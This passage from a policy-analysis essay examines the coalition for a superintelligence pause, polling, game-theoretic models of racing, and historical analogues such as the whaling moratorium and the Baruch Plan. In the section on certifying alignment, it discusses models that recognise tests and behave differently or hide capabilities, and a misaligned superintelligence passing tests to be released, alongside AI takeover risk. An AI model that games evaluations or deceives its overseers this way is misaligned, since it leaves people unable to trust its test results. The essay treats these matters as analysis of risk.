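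More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed. They include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the Future of Life Institute organised the drafting, which took several workshops and ended with a meeting in New Orleans to ratify the text. The Orange coalition filled a square in a few days, and Beissinger blames much of its incoherence on how quickly it formed. The AI coalition's slower, more deliberate process may mean that its leaders agree somewhat more firmly than Ukraine's revolutionaries did, though their followers took no part in the workshops.

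The signatories gave very different reasons for signing. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, warned about harm to children, lost jobs and extraordinary power in the hands of a few billionaires. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, supported the "spirit" of the principles and published its own statement on collective bargaining, copyright and workers' say over technology. Another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said some provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

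None of these four mentioned extinction when explaining their support. They may still take it seriously, but many signatories may belong to neither camp. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children, or an actor worried about being replaced, can sign all 33 principles without having thought much about superintelligence. If Congress offered such people strict rules on chatbots in return for dropping the prohibition, they might well accept.

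This is already a practical problem for legislators. According to an article carried by Hindustan Times, Brad Carson, co-founder of an Anthropic-backed group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that supporters of federal rules may have to compromise over whether bills cover only existential risks or also issues such as liability and children's use of chatbots. A long list of principles attracts more signatories, but each added demand is one that someone in Congress may reject.

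A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse the demands in public, but not why, which demands they would give up first, or how long they will stand by them. Elon Musk signed the institute's 2023 open letter and then joined the AI race with his own company, xAI, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. His case proves little about the other 30,000 signatories, though few of them had the money to start an AI company.

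Some signatories of the Pro-Human Declaration express principles that could support an overlapping consensus. Joe Allen of the campaign group Humans First described a range from reasonable techno-optimists to near-Luddites, and said that everyone, including one's ideological opponents, should have some say over the technology (Pplware, *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA*). The declaration also requires democratic support for decisions about how AI will transform society, and rejects "unilateral corporate or government decree". Someone who sincerely believed this would also oppose rule by their own side's superintelligence. But hardly any of the signatories have so far had a realistic chance of controlling one, so they have given up nothing by endorsing the principle.

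### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Bannon, a nationalist, spoke one after the other.

Sanders expressed both fears. He warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape control. He also complained that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions to gain more wealth and power, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes Bannon as saying "We're not doomers". He spoke mostly about the arrogance of technology companies and the threat from China, which puts him closer to the domination camp, although he also accused the companies of covering up the dangers of their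 products.

Sanders and Bannon both distrust the AI companies and want the government to restrain them, but they disagree about almost everything that would follow. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and said voluntary industry standards were no substitute for binding international safety rules. Bannon didn't want to wait for Congress. "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," he said, in remarks quoted by Scripps News.

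Their sharpest conflict is over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Bannon would cut off China's access to American chips and technology and send Chinese nationals in American laboratories back to China.

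The United States could try to combine the two approaches by restricting chips now and offering to relax the restrictions in return for a treaty. This might be the only way to win over many Republicans. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium that week, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and a quarantine is at least an attempt to answer that objection.

But a quarantine could also make China less willing to stop. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap makes the leading state more willing to pause and the trailing state less willing, so a quarantine that widened the American lead would make a pause easier to accept in Washington and harder in Beijing. A treaty would also need inspectors and some exchange of technical knowledge, which are difficult to arrange while one side is expelling the other's researchers.

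The disagreement about executive action also matters, especially to people who fear domination, because a president can issue an order quickly but can also withdraw it, or exempt a favoured company or the military. Bannon's preferred method also fits badly with the principle against government decree that he had signed in March, though he could reply that voters elected the president and that stopping a technology differs from imposing one. Both men's plans need Trump's cooperation, since Sanders was asking him to negotiate the treaty. The day before the assembly, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

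So Sanders and Bannon share a principle, that humans should control AI, but disagree about how to apply it. That is closer to Sunstein's reverse case than to his main sense of an incompletely theorized agreement, which would require them to agree on a policy. Curi found a similar pattern among other speakers, who broadly supported stronger safeguards but agreed much less about what those should be. Sanders and Bannon's alliance is also partly a negative coalition against the technology companies.

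The two camps' shared hostility to the companies could also divide them. Shortly before the assembly, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves called for a slowdown. Bannon responded that the companies were exploiting a crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". People who mainly fear extinction should welcome a slowdown that the companies organise, if it works, but those who mainly fear the companies might reasonably regard it as a trick.

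Two politicians are limited evidence about the two camps. Sanders holds both fears, so the alliance isn't a clean test of whether people with opposite fears can cooperate. It does show that the two men can disagree about China, Congress and the presidency and still appear together in public, though neither had yet had to accept the other's remedy. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the following day, so the demand was also attracting support beyond the two men.

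### What polls can tell apart

Polls could show whether ordinary supporters of a pause are more united than these politicians. Several pollsters have asked about a pause, and several about the dangers of AI, but in the polls described here, none asked supporters of a pause which danger was their main reason for supporting it.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online in February (*New Poll*, 2026). Sixty-nine percent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, while 9 percent disagreed. In a separate question, 69 percent preferred preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly to the view that concentration is natural.

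The two results don't show how many people support a prohibition because they fear concentrated power. Each answer was chosen by 69 percent of the sample, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 38 percent chose both. Anywhere from 55 percent to all of those who supported the prohibition could therefore also have opposed monopolies. Even a complete overlap wouldn't show their reasons, because a person can dislike monopolies and want to stop superintelligence for some other reason.

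The institute's most striking result is even less helpful. Eighty percent of respondents chose a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and privacy are protected, and companies are held responsible for harm. Only 10 percent chose fast progress with few rules. Someone who cared about just one item in the first vision would have chosen that vision. The institute also campaigns for these policies, and a less sympathetic pollster might have described the alternative more attractively.

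In September, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted to continue and 22 percent didn't know. By 2024 vote, support for a pause was 58 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right. Of all respondents, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This suggests that fear of extinction is common enough to explain much of the support, but respondents could equally have taken "the risks" to mean unemployment or a government with too much power.

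Public First also polled adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. People had to choose between saying that AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, and saying that development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Someone who was satisfied with current AI might choose the pause without being very afraid. Majorities in several countries also said they could accept falling behind others if their own country developed AI more responsibly, so fear of a rival's AI evidently doesn't drive those people.

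CBS News and YouGov came closest to separating the two fears when they interviewed 2,051 American adults later that week. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that even more worried that people would use it to harm others. The second worry is much broader than fear of domination, because it includes fraudsters and terrorists as well as dictators. The poll also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Many Americans seem to want AI to slow down and their own country to stay ahead, and they may not have considered which they would choose if they couldn't have both.

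The phrase "human control" is similarly ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. People who fear extinction and people who fear domination can both agree with that, but an AI that obeyed a dictator would also be under human control. Slightly less than half of adults said the same about competing with China, with Republicans more likely to say so than Democrats. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

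A pollster could also ask people who support a pause whether they would still want it if scientists agreed that people could reliably control a superintelligence, and whether they would still want it if their own country, or a party they trusted, were certain to be in control. The answers would show roughly how many supporters belong to each camp and how many would want the pause in both cases. They would be weaker evidence of what people would do if either situation arose, because turning down power is easier when the offer is hypothetical.

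## What happens if alignment is solved

Progress on alignment would affect the two camps very differently. In the worked example, better alignment lowers p in the formula for the value of development, (1 − p)[q + (1 − q)r]. The table shows this value as p falls. It includes hardliners who, like the domination camp, expect a rival to win, but think the rival's rule would be worse than extinction. The pause is worth 0.6 to everyone.

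| Chance of misalignment, p | Extinction camp (q = 0.5, r = 0.9) | Domination camp (q = 0.2, r = 0.2) | Hardliners (q = 0.2, r = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.20 |

### Who leaves and who stays

The extinction camp starts with p at 0.5, and some well-informed people are about that worried. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

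Once p falls below about 0.37, the camp does better by building, even though nobody would call alignment solved if there were still a 37 percent chance of losing everything. The threshold is so high because a v of 0.6 makes a pause much worse than success. Someone who cares a lot about later generations might put v at 0.9, and so support the pause until p fell to about 0.05. Because members' thresholds would differ, the camp would probably shrink gradually as the evidence improved.

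The domination camp still supports a pause even when p is 0, because it values development at only 0.36. It would have to raise r from 0.2 to 0.5 to want to build, and alignment research gives it no reason to do that.

This result holds even under a less optimistic view of the pause. The pause's value of 0.6 assumed a 40 percent chance of a later launch worth 0.75. Suppose instead that researchers solve alignment but nobody does anything about domination, so a later launch is worth only 0.36 to the domination camp. The pause is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.36, or about 0.44, which is still better than building now.

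For the extinction camp, leaving at this point would mean that the pause had worked, because researchers had used the time to solve alignment. But the domination camp would lose its allies just as the danger it fears became most likely. If its own side has a 20 percent chance of winning, the chance that a rival gets an obedient superintelligence is 40 percent when p is 0.5 and 80 percent when p is 0.

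### When better alignment makes things worse

For the hardliners, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the value of development from −0.10 to −0.18, because they value a misaligned AI at 0 and an aligned one at −0.2 on average. Alignment research makes development worse for them whenever r is below −q/(1 − q). That threshold is −0.25 with a 20 percent chance of winning and −1 with a 50 percent chance.

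Some critics of alignment research argue more broadly that methods for controlling AI will mostly serve the people who want power most. They also argue that because controllable AI is easier to sell, alignment research attracts investment and speeds up the whole field. One proposed remedy is for researchers to keep their alignment methods private, as some already do with work that makes AI more capable.

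The broader version is much less convincing for people who don't think a rival's rule would be worse than extinction. When r is 0.2, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the value of development from 0.18 to 0.32. Even if the same research destroyed their side's chance of winning, development would be worth 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, the same as before. Alignment research is good for most of the domination camp, though it doesn't solve their main problem. Secrecy could easily make that problem worse, since a company that kept the only working method to itself would have a monopoly on controllable superintelligence.

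The type of research matters too. Training an AI to follow orders more reliably mainly helps whoever gives the orders. Methods for finding hidden goals could help both camps, because an auditor could use them to look for goals the AI developed by accident and secret loyalties somebody gave it on purpose.

The reversal could still cause conflict within the alliance. The extinction camp wants a pause largely so that alignment research can catch up, and would want governments to fund that research. The hardliners would want the pause without the research, so the two groups could campaign together for a pause and then fight over research funding.

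### Extinction with obedient machines

Another argument is that people could solve alignment and die anyway. Its first premise is that developers will probably build AI that follows instructions before AI with good values of its own. Following instructions is a simpler goal, lets people correct their mistakes, and suits the people in charge.

Whoever first gets an aligned AI that can improve itself could try to stop everyone else from building one, by sabotaging their projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. But that might start a nuclear war, so many leaders wouldn't dare. If they didn't, more and more groups would acquire such an AI, and eventually someone would tell theirs to build up its strength in secret and attack. If attacking is much easier than defending, every group would know that whoever strikes first wins.

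These claims seem to conflict, because if a first strike is decisive, the first group to have such an AI could have used it to keep everyone else from getting one. But a decisive strike could still kill many people, so the group's leaders might delay long enough for someone less scrupulous to get the same option. Nuclear deterrence offers some comfort, since there has been no nuclear war. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they can't hide a growing arsenal as easily as an AI might hide a factory.

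This argument depends heavily on attack being easier than defence, which may not be true of superintelligence. If attack is easier, the extinction camp would have a reason to keep the pause even after alignment is solved. In the worked example, it makes no difference whether everyone dies because an AI disobeyed or because it obeyed someone who started a war. With p at 0, a 37 percent chance of such a war would be enough to keep the camp in favour of a pause.

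The two camps might still want different kinds of pause. The argument's most natural remedy is for a few governments with aligned AI to forbid everyone else to build it and enforce the ban with their own systems. That could prevent the war, but it is very close to what the domination camp fears.

### A model of firms that fear only disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models how progress on safety affects the incentive to race. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's readiness, advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is an ongoing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits,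 and this risk may grow as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold. If the firm pauses above the threshold, the risk remains until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, a leader may stop to let its rival catch up, and firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If they are already far above the threshold, they race, because waiting for safety would cost too much. An equilibrium is a pattern that neither firm can gain by leaving. Which patterns are equilibria depends on how the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing from the threshold would be, compares with two cutoffs:

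- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting cooperation on pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, both patterns are possible. Each firm gets 0.40 times its starting profits if both pace and about 0.34 times if both race. Both would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens should race too.

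Progress on safety can push the firms toward pacing or toward racing. If research speeds up and g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a racing firm pulls ahead of safety only slowly and gains little over a firm that paces. But if research instead makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, so that the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while g stays at 0.5, racing becomes the only equilibrium. Partial success on alignment could therefore destroy the cooperation that fear had made possible. Complete success would put the threshold permanently out of reach, and both firms would develop at full speed.

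Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a delay. A firm could race during the delay and build a lead before its rival noticed. With the hazard at 0.9 and g at 0.5, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing firm takes to raise its capability by 1. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

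The model leaves out the fear of a safe rival. A firm that falls behind loses some profit, but its profit never drops below zero, so losing to a safe rival is always better than a disaster. In the worked example, this means r is always positive. The firms stop cooperating once the danger is gone because they have nothing else to fear. Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but those governments could have a reason to restrain each other, or to race, that would remain however safe AI became.

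### Who could certify that alignment is solved

The firms in the model always know where the safety threshold is. In reality, someone would have to decide whether a superintelligence would be aligned before anyone had built one, and current methods for assessing much weaker systems have serious gaps.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of alignment training and safeguards.

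A finding that risk is low because capabilities are limited is very little evidence about p, since a superintelligence wouldn't have those limits. A government could easily quote "risk is low" as evidence for ending a pause, even though the finding would be out of date within the next few models. Good behaviour in today's systems calls for similar caution. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which was adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

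Testing more capable models may also get harder. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so they have to rely on artificial settings, which newer models are better at recognizing as artificial. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. The effect can also make a model look worse, since OpenAI found that models that often thought about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But a misaligned superintelligence that wanted people to release it would have a strong reason to pass.

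How good a test would have to be depends on v. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new alignment method works, which would leave p at 1 percent, and an 80 percent chance that it doesn't, which would leave p at 50 percent. Suppose also that a method that works always passes the test. A member of the extinction camp who puts v at 0.6 should support building after a pass, even if as many as two thirds of the methods that don't work would also pass. A member who puts v at 0.9 should support building only if no more than about 2 percent of them would pass. People who agree on all the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether it is good enough to justify building, and the more cautious might want a standard that no existing test comes near.

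The certifier would also need access and independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This problem would be worse between governments, because the details that could convince China that an American system was safe might also help China build one.

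Nearly everyone able to judge whether alignment is solved would have something to gain from the answer. A company or government that expected to win the AI race would want alignment declared solved early. People who fear domination might keep disputing the science after privately accepting it, because they would lose their allies if those allies believed alignment was solved.

### What happened to the whaling moratorium

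Something similar happened with whaling in 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision required the commission to review the halt using the best scientific advice, and by 1990 to assess its effects and consider other limits. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the vote. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers to agree on safe catches, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Some governments, such as Australia's, opposed commercial whaling no matter how many whales there were.

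The scientists worked on the uncertainty for more than eight years and produced the Revised Management Procedure, a method of setting safe catches for plentiful stocks even when the data are poor. The International Whaling Commission accepted a draft specification at its 1992 meeting, according to its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), and endorsed the procedure itself in 1994. The campaigning newspaper Animal People wrote at the time, in *Whales for missiles*, that the moratorium might end within a year.

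But the commission had decided not to consider any catch limit above zero until it had a system of inspectors and observers. Governments then argued for more than a decade about how many observers to send, how to trace whale meat with DNA records and who should pay. A compromise offered in 2004 failed partly because members could not agree whether finishing these rules should lead to the end of the moratorium. Some were evidently willing to discuss inspections without ever agreeing to let whaling resume. In 2006, the working group reported that the talks were at an impasse.

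The voting rule helped the whaling moratorium's supporters, because changing catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast. The moratorium passed in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, one more than it needed. In 2005, Japan proposed new rules that would have lifted it, and 23 members voted in favour and 29 against. Japan needed 39 of those 52 votes, so 14 votes against would have been enough to block the proposal. If the moratorium had needed the same majority for renewal, its 29 supporters would have been 10 votes short.

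A pause on superintelligence could survive the loss of the extinction camp's support in the same way. If lifting the pause took a large majority, a domination camp much too small to have won it could still keep it in place. So it matters a great deal whether researchers solve alignment before or after a pause begins. If they solved it first, the campaign for a pause would lose many of its supporters and might never succeed. Once a pause was in place, people who wanted to build superintelligence would have to win over some of those who still objected.

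Countries could still leave the pause. Norway was not bound by the international moratorium on commercial whaling because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. The moratorium survived both decisions because other countries could still protect the whales that Norway and Japan did not hunt. A pause on superintelligence might not survive even one departure if the country that left could build a superintelligence.

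Mistakes about whaling are also easier to correct, because the commission can lower a catch limit the following year if it proves too high. A government that wrongly concluded that alignment was solved might be unable to undo its mistake, which is a good reason to demand more certainty than whale scientists did. The rewards for leaving a pause are also far greater. Japan gave up a small industry for three decades, whereas a government that believed it could safely build a superintelligence would be giving up cures, wealth and perhaps lasting military dominance.

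The people still supporting the pause would also differ from the governments that upheld the whaling moratorium. A government that thinks killing whales is wrong has no reason to change its mind when its own fleet gets the quota. People who fear domination support the pause as a practical compromise rather than on principle, so a rival who had solved alignment might win some of them over by offering a share of control. Their blocking minority could therefore be much less stable than the one that kept the moratorium.

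Japan's experience could discourage the governments most able to build superintelligence from joining a pause. Japan waited for the science, saw the commission accept it, and still could not get the moratorium lifted. A government that expected to solve alignment first might refuse to join if it suspected that other members would keep the pause in place for reasons unrelated to alignment. The domination camp's determination to keep a pause going after alignment is solved could therefore make one harder to start.

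## What happens if the balance of power shifts

A shift in power would change q, the chance that one's own side controls the AI if it is aligned, whereas solving alignment would lower p, the chance of misalignment. In the table, q rises and the rest of the worked example stays the same, with a pause worth 0.6 to everyone.

| Chance that one's own side wins, q | Extinction camp (p = 0.5, r = 0.9) | Domination camp (p = 0.1, r = 0.2) | Hardliners (p = 0.1, r = −0.5) |
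|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A typical member of the domination camp does better by building once q passes about 0.58. For hardliners, the threshold is about 0.78, because they consider a rival's rule worse than extinction and so fear even a small chance of losing. The extinction camp prefers the pause at any q. Even if its own side were certain to win, building would be worth 0.5 and the pause 0.6. Winning adds almost nothing for its members because they think a rival's aligned AI would be nearly as good as their own side's.

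### Rivals inside the domination camp

Members of the domination camp fear one another, so they can't all be winning at once. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of winning. Both value development at 0.54 and prefer the pause. If the odds move to 80 and 20 percent, development is worth 0.756 to the stronger rival, which stops supporting the pause. Development is then worth only 0.324 to the weaker rival, which has more to fear than before and has lost its partner in the pause.

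With these numbers, both rivals want the pause only while each has between a 42 and a 58 percent chance of winning. This range is narrow, but it widens if they think misalignment is more likely. If both put p at 0.3 instead of 0.1, neither would want to leave until its chance of winning passed 82 percent. Having more contenders also helps. With p at 0.1, three equal rivals would each value development at 0.42, and one of them could gain 25 percentage points in its chance of winning before it wanted to leave.

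Rivals act on the odds they believe they have, and their estimates need not add up to 100 percent. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Japan's chief of staff thought an immediate attack had a fifty-fifty chance of success, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. If two AI powers each believed they had a 60 percent chance of winning, both would abandon the pause.

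The two sides couldn't easily correct the mistake by talking. Each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither would believe the other, and proving its strength might destroy its advantage. Japan could not explain how it planned to beat Russia without making victory less likely. Similarly, a laboratory that revealed its methods to prove its lead would enable its rivals to catch up.

### Why parity looks safe here and dangerous elsewhere

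In this calculation, rivals have more reason to pause when they are evenly matched, but in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a close rival is less willing to pause than a clear leader. The results differ because this section has so far assumed that the rivals choose together, so either both stop or both build. In strategic models like theirs, each side can race while the other waits.

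If a side that races alone is certain to win, two equal members of the domination camp face these values:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own side pauses | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Own side races | 0.90 | 0.54 |

At parity, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would rather pause together than race together. Each therefore has reason to agree to a pause but also to cheat on it. With these values, the chance of catching a cheat would have to exceed about 83 percent to deter cheating, compared with 74 percent in the earlier example.

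### Promises that a stronger side would not keep

Even perfect inspections wouldn't solve the commitment problem, which political scientists know from the study of war. Because war is destructive, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The commitment problem is one of Fearon's explanations for why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it. Nobody can enforce a bargain between states, so a state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

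Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer an equal split, which gives each 0.5. But both know that one state's chance of winning a war will soon rise from 50 to 80 percent. That state could then expect 0.64 from fighting and would accept no less, leaving the other at most 0.36. The other state can expect 0.4 from fighting now, so it fights now, although both would have been better off with an equal split that lasted.

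*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalises this. A bargain breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would lose by fighting, so the dangerous shifts are large and rapid. In this example, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The bargain can break down even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. Fearon also stresses that the declining state needn't expect an attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept".

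In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to reassure them by promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

A pause has the same weakness. Suppose that within a few years, new chip factories will give one of the two equal rivals an 80 percent chance of winning a race. That rival will then want to leave the pause, and the other will face a race worth 0.324. Leaving aside the value of the years in between, the side that expects to fall behind does better to start racing today, while a race is still worth 0.54 to it. Even a 22 percent chance that its rival will pull ahead and leave is enough to make racing today the better choice.

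A steady shift in one country's favour is more dangerous to a pause than an unpredictable one. If either rival is equally likely to pull ahead, the pause is always worth at least the 0.54 that each could get by racing now, because each might be the one that gains.

Cooperation between rivals often survives because a cheated partner can retaliate next time. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation doesn't protect them, however often they expect to meet, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals might likewise be unable to retaliate.

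The weaker side might also try to stop its rival by force. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Its methods could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes. That is one researcher's guess, and fear of American retaliation is a strong reason for China to hold back. But Delaney also doubts that the United States could reassure China by promising not to use a decisive advantage, because the usual international pressure would no longer work on a country that had one.

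### Chips, secrets, thefts and elections

Some shifts in power give more warning than others. Building up domestic chip production takes years and is largely visible to other countries, which gives them time to respond. But because they can predict the shift, they also have a reason to act early.

Secret research could cause a large, sudden shift. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling about threefold a year, and a single discovery can bring a much larger gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth around two years of ordinary progress. A government laboratory that found something comparable during a pause might shift the balance of power before anyone else knew. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts research as well as large training runs. They think this is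 feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Model theft usually narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals. Delaney notes that a country able to keep stealing the leader's models might never fall far behind, although China might have too few chips to make full use of them. By restoring parity, theft could make both sides want a pause. But a leader that expects its secrets to be stolen has a reason to use its advantage before it loses them.

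For people who mainly fear their own government, elections can move q further than any of these. An opposition party might put its chance of controlling a national superintelligence at 20 percent, then raise that to 80 percent when it took office. It would then have little reason to keep the pause it had campaigned for, and its opponents would have a new reason to want one. Powell notes that one Congress can't bind another. His model includes a faction that chooses a costly war over a good settlement because victory would help it stay in power. A government that expected to lose the next election could similarly be tempted to end a pause while it still controlled the programme.

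### Whose lead a pause would freeze

The value of a pause also depends on who would be ahead when it ended. As in the earlier calculation, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, an outcome worth 0.5, and a 40 percent chance that someone launches it later. Suppose also that researchers solve alignment before any launch. One of two rivals has an 80 percent chance of winning today, and both otherwise use the domination camp's numbers.

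| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| A pause that preserves the lead | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| A pause in which the follower catches up | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The follower prefers either pause to building now, but the leader rejects both. The leader would accept the pause that preserved its lead only if it put p, the probability of misalignment, above 24 percent, and the pause that erased its lead only if it put p above 36 percent. People who fear domination therefore need the extinction camp's argument to hold a leading state to a pause, because their own argument works mainly on states that expect to lose.

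The American and Chinese governments would probably disagree about which side the pause favored. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, and estimate that a halt by the United States alone would let the nearest Chinese company catch up in about six months. A Chinese official could reply that the United States would keep its larger stock of chips throughout the pause and could restart first.

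### The American atomic monopoly

Governments had a similar argument in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces that year's plans for international control of atomic energy. The most detailed, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, would have created an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility. Its drafters wanted to spread these facilities among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the authority collapsed.

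President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once an adequate control system was working, with punishments that no country could veto. He argued that punishment had to be swift and certain because, by his estimate, a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

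Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, measures to ensure compliance would be considered only after that. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

Each plan required one side to give up its main protection before it could be sure the other would comply. Baruch wanted an early survey of Soviet resources, which would have told the Americans a great deal while they still had their bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies. The United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to go ahead. Under Gromyko's plan, the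 United States would have disarmed without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The United States was also bringing its soldiers home from Europe, and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet troops who remained there.

Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned Baruch's proposal as a way to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

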